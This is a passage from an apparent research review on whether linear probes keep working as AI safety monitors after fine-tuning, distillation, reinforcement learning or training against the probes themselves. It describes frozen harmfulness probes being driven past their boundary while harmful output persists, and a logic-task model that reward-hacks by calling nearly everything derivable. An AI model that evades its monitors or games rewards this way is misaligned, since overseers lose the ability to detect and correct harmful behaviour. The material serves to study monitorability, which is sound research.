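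Tsatsos fitted a probe on each base model and found that it worked about as well, unchanged, on the successors. The same alarming words appeared in both classes of prompts, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors. On a second set of prompts, which was not used to fit the probes, the changes were between −0.015 and +0.053.

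A little geometry explains why. A probe reads only the part of an activation that lies along its own direction. If the line between the two group averages has length D and turns away from the probe by an angle θ, the probe still picks up D·cos θ, which at 30° is 87% of D. For two equally spread, round, bell-shaped groups that are d standard deviations apart,

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, a newly fitted probe reached 0.930, which corresponds to d = 2.09. The safety direction had turned by 35.1°, whose cosine is 0.818. The old probe should therefore have kept a separation of 1.71, for an AUROC of about 0.886. It scored 0.897.

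In all four distilled models, the old probe kept 88% to 98% of its separation, more than the 82% to 86% the angle predicts. Some of the turning was probably at right angles to the probe, in directions it doesn't measure. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory because it rests on four models.

As a control, Tsatsos also built 38 other directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. Distillation rotated these about as far as the safety direction, and it rotated the length direction further. A claim about reward would need the same kind of control. A developer who finds that a toxicity direction rotated by 30° during probe training should check how far a few dozen unrelated directions rotated before attributing the change to the probe.

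A 35° turn during fine-tuning is a mild relocation. The turned direction still has most of its length along the old one, whereas two directions picked at random from a space with 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular.

### Reinforcement learning can change very little or a great deal

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also examined one checkpoint per model family that other researchers had trained from the base model using only reinforcement learning. The checkpoints' activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models' (1 means the same direction), and the old probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

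*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compares Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained on school mathematics with GRPO. In each model, the direction of interest separates 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual recall questions. The cosine between the two models' directions averaged 0.453 over the 28 layers, an angle of about 63°. Around layer 15, the cosine fell to 0.17. A probe fitted on the trained model still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00, the same as a probe fitted on the original.

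This also looks like relocation, and a much larger one. But Nabi reports results only for refitted probes, so we don't know how well the old probe would have done. There were also no control directions, so the whole space may have rotated and carried this direction with it. That seems likely, because at the last layer the same prompt's activations in the two models had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49.

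Nabi didn't train the second model and can't say which part of its training caused the change. The contrast with Tsatsos's checkpoints could come from differences in learning rate, KL penalty strength, number of steps or model size. Together with Elcock and colleagues' results, the contrast suggests that reinforcement learning often changes representations less than supervised fine-tuning does, but this may not hold for a particular run.

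### When a rotation leaves meaning intact

Suppose training rotates every activation *h* at some layer to *Qh*, and rotates a direction *w* that later layers read to *Qw*. Rotations preserve inner products, so

(*Qw*)·(*Qh*) = *w*·*h*.

If everything the later layers read rotates in this way, those layers receive exactly the same numbers as before. The model behaves identically, and its features respond to the same inputs and have the same effects. Their meaning therefore stays the same, whether the rotation is 5° or 90°.

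A direction that has turned during fine-tuning keeps its meaning only if the later layers turn with it, and cosines can't show whether they do. To test this, a researcher would push the old model's activations along the old direction and the new model's along the new one, then compare the effects on the output. Neither Tsatsos nor Nabi did this, as both acknowledge. Their results are compatible with both unchanged meaning and a feature that the later layers now use differently.

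Part of a measured rotation may be an artifact of how the direction was found. In Nabi's original model, before any reinforcement learning, two standard methods (the difference of averages and the coefficients of a fitted probe) gave directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.73 near layer 15, although each separated the groups almost perfectly. When many directions work equally well, two separately fitted probes can differ considerably even on the same model. The difference of averages is a better measure of rotation because it doesn't require choosing among those directions.

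*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a penalty that limits rotation by holding the strongest directions of each weight matrix close to their original values while a model trains on mathematics. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 47.3 before training, 41.1 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 42.8 with the penalty, so limiting rotation recovered about a quarter of the loss. However, the distance that activations moved was a poor guide to how much the model lost. In the same experiment, a method called dynamic fine-tuning moved the model's average activations especially far, yet the model still scored 43.8. The paper attributes this to weaker learning of the mathematics.

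### What CKA measures

A cosine compares one direction at a time. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two whole representations. A researcher runs the same inputs through both models, subtracts each model's average activation, and computes the inner product of every pair of inputs. This gives one table for each model, *K* and *L*. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes linear CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables:

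CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / ( √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ²) · √(Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²) ).

CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all the activations, scaling them by one factor or adding the same offset to each leaves CKA at 1, so a low value means the activations have changed in some other way.

CLIP encodes images and captions in a shared space, and can classify a photo by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.40 between CLIP's image representations before and after standard fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos.

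Morelli and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a learned dictionary of features that rebuilds each activation from a few of its entries. Its error was 22% of the variance in activations on the original model and 128% on the fine-tuned model, where returning zero for every image would have been more accurate. Only 19% of the original features remained after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning erased about 80% of the semantic concepts.

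The measurements don't show that features disappeared, because the dictionary, like a frozen probe, can't distinguish features that have moved from features that are gone, and the paper reports no dictionary trained afresh on the new model. CLIP's original caption-based classifier averaged 86.7% accuracy on four other image collections before fine-tuning and 83.1% after, which suggests that much of the original representation survived. (The second figure comes from an earlier paper's run of the same method, and the collections mostly show everyday objects like those in ImageNet.) In CLIP, some features probably moved and others changed in strength, while some may have changed scope or disappeared.

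CKA couldn't settle the matter, because it weights each distinction by how much of the variance it accounts for. Take four texts, covering each combination of toxic or harmless and French or English. Let one number in the activation be ±1 for toxicity and another ±3 for language. If training changes these to ±3 and ±1, both distinctions remain perfect and even the old probes still work. Each feature contributes to the table in proportion to its square, so

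CKA = (1·9 + 9·1) / (√(1² + 9²) · √(9² + 1²)) = 18/82 ≈ 0.22.

It is just as easy to construct the opposite error, where CKA stays high even though the model has lost a distinction. If a model represents toxicity as ±1 and language as ±10, and training sets the toxicity number to 0 for every text, the toxicity distinction is completely lost. CKA between the representations before and after training is still 0.99995.

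*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that the raw linear CKA between networks computing the same function can tend to zero. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a demonstration in which moving a single data point reduced the CKA between two identical representations almost to zero without affecting how well the classes separated.

Conversely, a CKA of 1.00 doesn't guarantee that each feature stayed as it was. When Morelli and colleagues penalised the squared distance between old and new activations during fine-tuning, CKA was 1.00, but only 67% of the original dictionary features remained. This figure can exaggerate the loss, because the dictionary keeps only the few strongest features for each image, and small changes near the cut-off can swap one feature for another.

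### What a working probe leaves open

A probe can keep working after training even if it never detected the intended concept. Tsatsos tested the probes for unsafe prompts on benign requests that sound dangerous. The base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of these requests, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. Such a probe would transfer well between two models that both encode an alarming tone, even if the concept of harm had changed.

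On the distilled models, the share of these benign requests that the same probes flagged jumped to between 38% and 68%. But the probes' AUROC for telling such requests from truly toxic ones changed by only −0.015 to +0.042, so they ranked the two about as well as before. This makes a shifted offset, as in Shire and Kim's updated models, a likelier explanation than the feature widening to cover anything that sounds bad.

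Nabi's labels have a similar weakness. A classifier using only word counts separated the reasoning problems from the factual questions with an AUROC of 0.99.

An experiment on activation oracles shows that later layers may no longer use a concept as before, even when a probe reads the right concept. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which it receives along with the question. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy had to use a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. They then trained a set of oracles, using the same recipe for each and varying only the model that supplied the activations.

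An oracle trained on the "leaf" player's activations was, surprisingly, especially bad at finding "leaf". The clearest results came from players that had been trained only on the game and gave helpful clues. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B identified their secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a player with a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a player with the same word. Every oracle did worse on players trained to refuse, and the gaps between oracles were smaller.

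The information had reached the oracles. When a player was giving hints, a probe on an oracle's late activations identified which of the five words was in play about 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, whether or not the oracle had trained on a player with a secret. Bersia and Gaintseva also passed those activations through the oracle's output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The median rank of "leaf" was 3 in the oracle trained on the original model and 8,788 in the "leaf" oracle.

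The oracle still distinguishes the "leaf" player from the others, but the distinction no longer leads to the word "leaf", so its role has changed. In support of this reading, when the researchers removed the oracle's training updates only from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word rose more consistently than when they removed updates from anywhere else. The blind spot was also specific to the word. Given a player with two secrets, leaf and moon, the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

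The same players appear in the probe's training and test data, so the probe could be recognising a player by some quirk of its activations and not by its word. Bersia and Gaintseva raise this problem for probes on the players' own activations, and it also applies inside the oracle. But they found that probes fitted on one group of players could recognise the word in players trained under different rules, which a quirk wouldn't explain. The experiment with layers 18 to 23 doesn't depend on a probe, but it uses a single base model and artificial secrets, so we still don't know how often ordinary fine-tuning rewires a concept in this way.

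## When the training loss acts on the representation itself

Fine-tuning on mathematics or code changes a model's features as a by-product. If the developer instead computes the loss from a feature's reading, training acts on that feature directly and could change it in ways that ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't. Researchers have studied this longest in concept bottleneck models, networks whose internal units carry human labels. Each label gives a unit's intended meaning, which researchers can compare with what the unit comes to encode.

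### Three ways to train a labelled unit

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such networks to grade arthritis from knee X-rays and to identify birds from photographs. The bird network first computes 112 numbers, each for an attribute such as a particular wing colour or beak shape, and then predicts the species from those numbers alone. A birdwatcher who sees that the network has the wing colour wrong can type in the right value, and the network recomputes the species. This correction is called an intervention on the concept.

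Let *g* be the part of the network that turns an image into concept values, and *f* the part that turns concept values into a species. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training them:

- In independent training, *g* learns to predict the human attribute labels, and *f* learns to predict the species from those same human labels.
- In sequential training, *g* learns as before, and *f* then learns to predict the species from *g*'s outputs.
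- In joint training, both parts learn at once by reducing L_task + λ·L_concept. L_task measures errors about the species, L_concept measures errors about the attributes, and λ sets how much the attributes count.

Only joint training sends the gradient of the species error back into *g*, so the task directly shapes the units only in the jointly trained network. Joint training seemed to improve the species predictions without making the attribute predictions worse. On the bird photographs, the species error was 19.9% with joint training and 24.3% with sequential training, and the attribute error was 3.1% with joint training and 3.4% with sequential training.

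### A leaking unit

Part of that improvement may come from units that carry information beyond their labelled concepts. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on the knee X-rays by training networks with a single labelled unit. For one of the ten concepts, a predictor given the true human value had a root-mean-square error of 0.80 on the severity grade. The joint network had an error of 0.44, even though it could predict the grade only through that concept's unit. With all ten concepts it did barely better, at 0.42. The unit must have carried information about severity that the concept doesn't contain, which is known as leakage.

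A toy example shows what leakage does to a unit's meaning. Suppose a system should remove a text if it is toxic or spam, but the developers have labels only for toxicity. They train a network with one unit, labelled "toxic". A quarter of the texts are only toxic, a quarter only spam, a quarter both and a quarter neither. After training, the unit outputs 0.1 for texts that are neither, 0.4 for texts that are only spam, and 0.9 for all toxic texts. The final layer removes every text for which the unit's output is above 0.25.

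The unit scores perfectly on the usual measures. A threshold of 0.5 picks out exactly the toxic texts, and AUROC is 1. The removal decisions are also all correct, whereas decisions based on the true toxicity label alone could be correct at most 75% of the time. But if a moderator sees a toxicity reading of 0.4 on a piece of spam and corrects it to the true value of 0, the system keeps the spam. The correction makes the decision wrong because the final layer uses the unit as a signal for removal rather than toxicity.

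Joint training favours this outcome. With the usual cross-entropy loss, moving the unit from 0.1 to 0.4 on spam adds about 0.41 to the concept loss per spam text, or 0.20 on average over all non-toxic texts. Telling spam apart from harmless text lowers the task loss by up to 0.69 per non-toxic text. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 3.4. Even then, the unit could output 0.10 on harmless text and 0.11 on spam, which adds very little to the concept loss, and a steep enough final layer could still use the gap to tell them apart.

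Leakage can also arise without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained one unit to detect handwritten 4s and another to detect 5s, on images that contained neither digit. The units were not trained to distinguish odd digits from even ones, and the true labels could not help, since every image was "not a 4" and "not a 5". But a second network could predict odd or even from the two units' outputs with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The first unit's output depends on how much an image looks like a 4, so it also encodes something about the image's shape.

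Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the network had to predict whether at least two of three independent properties were present, but it had labelled units for only two of them. A classifier given the true values of those two could reach an AUROC of at most 0.875, yet the jointly trained network reached 0.999. Each of its two units also encoded information about the third, unlabelled property, predicting it with an AUROC of about 0.75. Because the properties were independent, a unit that encoded only its own property would score 0.5.

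### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage in terms of mutual information. I(a; b) is the number of bits that knowing a saves in describing b, and the entropy H(y) is the number of bits needed to describe y. If *c* is the true value of a concept, *ĉ* the unit's output and *y* the task label, the concepts-task leakage score of a unit is

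CTL = max(0, [I(*ĉ*; *y*) − I(*c*; *y*)] / H(*y*)).

In the moderation example, the decision to remove or keep a text has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true toxicity label supplies 0.31 of those bits and the leaking unit supplies all 0.81, so CTL is 0.50/0.81, or about 0.62. A second score, for interconcept leakage, is positive when two units carry more information about each other than the true concepts do.

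Parisini and colleagues then compared these scores with the effect of interventions. Two networks trained on images of coloured shapes both had concept and task accuracies of 1.000, and they differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. When the researchers replaced every unit's output with the true concept value, the network with the higher λ did as well as a final layer trained on the true values, and the other fell short of it by 0.674. Concept accuracy therefore didn't show whether a network's final layer used the concepts as labelled or for something else.

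Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the damage from intervening ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. This fits the toy example, where a higher λ shrinks the gap between spam and harmless text but doesn't have to close it. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), a paper on reducing leakage, similarly concludes that leakage harms the use of concepts much more than their detection.

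A low leakage score is also ambiguous. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed CTL for four kinds of concept model, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and ECBM scored 0.002. But ECBM predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts, so leakage through its concept units would not help it predict the label. Mutual information is also hard to estimate. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of a related score depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

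None of these scores shows which part of the input a unit responds to. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined this with bird networks that compute each attribute from a small patch of the photograph. Adding joint training let a new classifier identify the species from the units with 55% accuracy, up from 43%, but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Koh and colleagues' joint networks had shown no such drop. One plausible reason is that their networks could use the whole bird to predict both attributes and species, while a unit limited to one patch has less information for doing both.

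The same audit found that even without joint training, units for the body, wing and tail mostly responded to the bird's head. Every photograph of a species had the same training labels, and the head is a good clue to the species, so it predicted the wing label well. When each photograph was labelled separately, the units for body attributes peaked near the body 46% of the time, up from 18%. Because the units didn't match their names from the start, a researcher who checked them only after joint training could easily blame the task loss for the mismatch.

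### Can a leaking unit keep its meaning?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign. Human labels are rarely complete, so a network that uses only those labels will often be inaccurate. Whether leakage is benign depends on whether the extra information stays separate from the part of the representation that an intervention changes.

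Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network to identify bird species using 22 labelled units and 500 unlabelled ones. He added a loss that trains the network to predict the species correctly when all the labelled units are set to their true values. The network's species accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained network without the unlabelled units. Its labelled units were about as accurate, and interventions on them still helped. He then compared the five inputs with the largest final-layer weights for each species. The two networks shared 4.3 of the five on average, but only 2.0 without the added loss. Two networks that differed only in their random starting point shared about 4.5.

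If meaning depends on role, this is decent evidence that a concept can keep its meaning in a network that also uses other information. But shared weights are a crude measure of role, and the result depends on training the final layer to respond properly to corrected concepts, which joint training alone does not encourage. In the moderation example, the extra loss would penalise the final layer for keeping spam after a moderator has set the toxicity unit to 0. The network would then have to carry information about spam elsewhere.

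### Training a language model against a probe

The concept loss trains each unit to match its human labels, whereas a penalty on a frozen probe's score only trains the model to keep that score low. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, examined whether such a penalty could make a model harmless or honest, and what happens when the probe also keeps learning from labelled examples.

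To study harmfulness, the researchers needed models that comply with harmful requests, so they used Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal behaviour removed, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism. To study dishonesty, they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. They fitted the harmfulness probes on harmful and benign answers, and the dishonesty probes on deceptive and honest ones.

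At each training step the model wrote answers to eight prompts of each kind, such as eight harmful and eight benign ones. The probe then scored every token of the answers, at layer 19 for harmfulness and at layers 20 to 35 for dishonesty. For one layer, the loss was

L = (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β·KL.

Here T is the number of answer tokens, hₜ is the activation at token t, and zₖ is the score from probe k, which is positive when the probe detects the unwanted property. The first term is the penalty described earlier, a hinge loss whose gradient is zero once a score falls to −1. Some runs used a single linear probe. Others used 16 probes on non-linear features of the activation, and any one of these probes could flag a token. Replacing the hinge loss with cross-entropy, whose gradient never quite reaches zero, gave very similar results.

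The KL term averages over a fixed pool of ordinary instructions and answers, not over the trained model's own outputs. β was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models.

After each update to the model, the researchers either left the probe frozen or updated it on the original labelled answers. In a third version, they fitted a new probe each time. This behaved much like updating the existing probe. Training lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for dishonesty.

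### Frozen and updated probes

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. StrongREJECT measures how much usable help an answer gives with a harmful request, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score stayed high because the shift described earlier moved both harmful and benign answers across the probe's boundary. In Llama, this shift took only the first few steps.

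Updating the probes worked much better, as the harmfulness scores on 40 held-out requests show:

| Model and probe | Before training | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Llama, 16 non-linear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

These scores are somewhat noisy. Another evaluation on the same 40 requests gave 0.35 instead of 0.22 for Llama with an updated linear probe. But the gap between frozen and updated probes is much larger than this difference. For comparison, DPO with 750 pairs of answers brought Mistral to 0.15 and Llama to 0.52.

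The researchers chose checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The models therefore became safer without a large loss of general ability. They became less useful on harmful topics in particular, partly because their answers there were often incoherent.

Updated probes also made Qwen3-14B more honest on MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to contradict that belief. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with the 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The evaluation used 100 prompts, and the researchers picked the best checkpoint using scores on MASK itself, so these figures probably overstate the improvement a little. Selection is unlikely to explain all of it, though, because the gains are large.

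Linear probes fitted from scratch after training reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. For dishonesty they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 on the originals. Both properties could therefore still be detected from the representations, and a developer who wants to monitor such a model can fit a new probe.

This is weaker evidence that the concept kept its meaning. The new probes classified stored answers with fixed labels, so they could have relied partly on the answers' wording. Parisini and colleagues' two networks had identical, perfect concept accuracy, but one used its concepts for something other than their labels. An AUROC of 0.9 on stored answers doesn't show how the trained model uses the distinction when it receives a new request.

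### When a bomb becomes a dish

In the checkpoints the researchers selected from the runs with updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct refuses, while the version with refusal removed starts to give instructions. After probe training, that version instead describes a "bomb" in cooking as an exceptionally tasty dish and gives a recipe for chicken fajitas.

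Other responses were harmless in different ways. When asked for a harassing message about a colleague, one model wrote a friendly one. Some replies appeared to comply but had no real content, such as a computer-hijacking program that called functions that don't exist. A request for help with counterfeit money led to a meditation on rivers and mountains. Many outputs, especially from Mistral, repeated a sentence, counted upwards or trailed off.

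The scarcity of refusals is unsurprising because neither model tended to refuse at the start and the training included no examples of refusal. The model computes its next words from the answer's activations, which the penalty pushes towards those of benign answers. Once the model has begun a sentence about a bomb, this push might well make "dish" more likely than "device". This mechanism is a guess, but it would also explain the disrupted text, since a large enough push could leave the activations in a state that matches no sensible continuation.

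The model could have come to produce the bomb recipe in two ways. It may now encode the request differently, so that it no longer represents "bomb" in this context as an explosive. That would change the scope of whatever feature represents dangerous requests, and it would be fair to say that the model's understanding had changed. Alternatively, the model may still represent the request as dangerous, but that information now leads to a recipe. In that case, the feature's role may have changed, or training may have altered only the later steps that produce the answer.

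Several details suggest that training changed the model's output. The probes scored only the answer's tokens, so the loss didn't act directly on the encoding of the request, although shared weights could still have changed that encoding. The reply about the colleague begins by promising a "respectful and supportive" message, which is hard to explain unless the model had detected the hostility of the request. One disrupted reply to a question about tax evasion kept repeating that hiding income illegally is an important issue to address, which is on topic and close to the request's wording.

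A further experiment suggests that little had been erased. The researchers took the Llama model that had been trained with 16 updated probes and trained it again on 400 harmless conversations. Its harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.12 after the same training. Harmless conversations are unlikely to have taught the model from scratch to recognise a dangerous request or fulfil it. It had more probably kept both abilities, and the extra training undid the adjustment that kept them out of its answers.

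The study cites another observation as evidence that the harmful concept survived. When a model trained with an updated probe turned the bomb request into a dessert recipe, a newly fitted probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". But the recipe is harmless, so the probe may just be detecting the word, much as the probes for unsafe prompts in Tsatsos's study often fired on harmless requests that sounded alarming. The observation is compatible with either explanation.

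A more direct test is possible because the researchers left the original weights alone and trained an adapter, a small set of changes that can be switched on or off. An experimenter could keep the adapter off while the model processes the request, then switch it on for the answer. In a second run, the adapter would be on for the request and off for the answer. If the recipe appears only when the adapter was on for the request, the training changed how the model reads the request. If the recipe appears whenever the adapter is on for the answer, the change is mainly in the output.

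The split would be imperfect, because a model can keep interpreting a request while it writes. Mixing two sets of weights could also garble the text on its own, so the experimenter would need to run the same procedure on harmless requests.

A second test would ask the trained model a multiple-choice question about the original request, such as whether the writer wants an explosive or a recipe. The model would answer with a single letter, which the probe is unlikely to penalise. If the model chose "explosive" but wrote the fajitas recipe when given the request directly, that would be strong evidence that it had understood the request. The test should include pairs of requests that use the same word in both senses, such as "bomb" in a request for an explosive and in a genuine request for a bath bomb. Otherwise, a model that answers "recipe" to everything would look as if it had changed its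 understanding only of explosives.

The honesty experiment comes closer to including such a test, because MASK measures the model's belief separately. In one published example, the original and trained models both answer, when asked plainly, that *Tyrannosaurus rex* existed. When instructed to write an article proving that it never did, the original model makes up whistleblowers and suppressed records, while the trained model responds that the animal is well documented. In this example, at least, the training seems to have left the belief in place and changed how the model uses it under pressure, as intended. The trained models' answers also stayed coherent.

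### What a 90-degree turn shows

The updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their starting direction, while the frozen probe stayed fixed. The study takes this as a sign that the probes were following a harmfulness direction that rotated as the model trained. A direction that has turned 90 degrees has no component along its original one. This is far more than the 35 degrees by which distillation turned Tsatsos's safety directions, and it might suggest that the concept had moved somewhere entirely new.

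A probe's direction can differ from the concept's direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers, with harmful answers at (1, 1) and benign ones at (−1, −1). A probe that reads only the first number separates the groups perfectly, and so does one that reads only the second. The directions of these two probes are at right angles, even though the model is unchanged.

Now suppose the first probe supplies a penalty, and training responds by setting the first number to −1 for every answer. The groups move to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). An updated probe has to use the second number, so its direction turns by 90 degrees. But training only removed one of two copies of the harmfulness information and left the other unchanged. If later layers had used only the second number to produce the answer, the feature would play the same role as before.

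Real activations have thousands of numbers, so there are many more ways for good probes to differ. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) applied three standard methods to a language model's activations and found three different directions, all of which separated the classes cleanly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains one source of such differences. The difference of averages depends only on the centres of the two groups, whereas logistic regression finds the direction that best classifies the individual examples. Nabi's two directions in one unchanged model were already about 43 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.73).

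A 90-degree turn could therefore mean that the feature moved, that one of several copies of it was lost, or that many directions work and the fitting procedure landed on a different one. Most likely it reflects a combination of these. The turn shows that the updated probes did more than reset their thresholds, since that wouldn't have changed their direction, but it doesn't show that "harmful" came to mean something else.

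Three simple controls would help show whether the probe turned because the model's activations changed. First, one could fit several probes on the original model, with different random starts and different samples of labelled answers, and measure the angles between them. If those angles were already 70 degrees, a turn to 90 would be weak evidence of a change. Second, one could keep updating a probe for the same number of steps while the model stays fixed, because the extra fitting alone might turn it. Third, one could use the same stored answers to measure the difference of averages before and after training.

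Measuring the old probe's AUROC on the trained model would also help. If it stayed high even though the new probe was at 90 degrees to the old one, the model would have to encode the distinction along both directions. If it fell to 0.5, the old direction would no longer carry the distinction, but the new direction might have carried it since before training. Applying the new probe to the original model would test this, since a high AUROC would mean that the new direction already carried the distinction.

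## When a probe supplies the reward or ranks the answers

Unlike a differentiated penalty, a reward or ranking based on a probe's score doesn't push directly on how a model encodes its answers. Probes have mostly kept working when used in these ways, but that may be because little was pushing on the features they read. If so, the fact that they kept working is weak evidence about how reward affects what those features mean.

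### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter chat model, to make fewer false claims and to correct the ones it did make. They estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, as the judge would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps. To reduce the cost, they used Gemini to label a set of examples in advance, then fitted probes that predict those labels from Gemma's activations. Computing the rewards with these probes cost about $3,800.

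The examples came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemma answered the questions, and Gemini picked out each checkable claim and looked up whether the evidence supported it. Gemini also graded Gemma's attempts to repair its false claims. The researchers then fitted four probes to the original Gemma's activations:

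- The localisation probe finds where each claim starts and ends.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is false. Its AUROC on held-out examples was 0.94.
- The retraction probe estimates whether a response properly withdraws a false claim.
- The correction probe estimates whether a response properly replaces a false claim with a true one.

As Gemma writes an answer, the localisation and classification probes flag suspect claims. For each flagged claim, Gemma receives a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. The retraction or correction probe then grades Gemma's response. A retraction only has to identify the doubtful claim and admit uncertainty, so the researchers expected the model to learn retractions more easily than corrections. To keep it from making too few corrections, they adjusted the reward to favour a 60:40 mix of corrections and retractions.

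As described earlier, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The training ran for 360 steps.

### Where the 58% came from

On 999 held-out questions, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, with Gemini again as the judge. Out of every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, the reduction breaks down roughly as follows:

- 10 disappear because the trained model writes fewer false claims to begin with.
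- 35 disappear because the system inserts corrections and retractions into the answer while the model is still writing, and the text that follows contains fewer errors.
- 13 disappear, on balance, because the model corrects or retracts them.

Only the first 10 are a change in how the model writes without help. Much of the 35 doesn't depend on the training. When the original model ran with the same monitoring probes and inserted its own corrections, this effect alone removed about 25 hallucinations in 100. Overall, the original model with this help did about as well as the trained model without inserted corrections, which reduced hallucinations by 31%. Training, together with picking the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim, therefore added roughly 27 points.

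The 10-point drop seems to be a real change in behaviour. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so it didn't hallucinate less by making fewer claims. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, it chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so the quality of the writing hardly changed. The reward graded only the responses to flagged claims, so the improvement in ordinary answers must have carried over from that task, much as a reward for polite replies can change a feature that other behaviour depends on.

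One weakness is that Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades. If Gemini regularly mislabels some kind of false claim as true, the probes will tend to reward such claims and the evaluation will count them as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### What the surviving probes show

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. The model wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim. The system took the most common action among them, such as a retraction, and kept the response the probe scored highest. The probes read the frozen copy's activations in one run and the trained model's in the other. The chosen responses corrected or retracted false claims about equally often in both runs, and the researchers conclude that the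 probes could still rank responses after the training.

This is weak evidence about direct pressure on activations, because the reward wasn't computed from the trained model's activations. The feature could still have moved, because the weights that produce it also affect what the model writes. The result suggests that 360 steps didn't move it far enough to spoil the selection. Prasad and colleagues go further in their summary and write that changing behaviour turned out to be far easier than changing representations. The experiment didn't compare the two, since only a change in behaviour could increase the reward. It does suggest that giving better corrections was easier than writing bad ones that fooled the probe. Prasad and colleagues also call the result "only a first data point", which seems right.

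The test is also fairly insensitive. Lowering every score by the same amount would not change which response ranks first, so the test can't detect such a shift. Two different rankings can also pick different responses that are equally good, and if most of the 32 responses are acceptable, even a random choice will usually succeed. Removing this selection step made the full system only slightly worse, so a probe that had lost some accuracy might not have hurt performance much. A stronger test would compare the two sets of scores response by response, including on corrections that sound confident but are false. The transfer test also used only one training run, from one random seed.

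A probe can still work after reinforcement learning has made the model's behaviour much worse. Bottman and Oblomkov used a reward that didn't involve a probe to train a model on a logic task, in which it had to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. In some runs the model stopped attempting the honest answer "underivable" and called nearly everything derivable, because that answer earned a guaranteed reward. A linear probe fitted before training could still read the correct answer from the model's activations.

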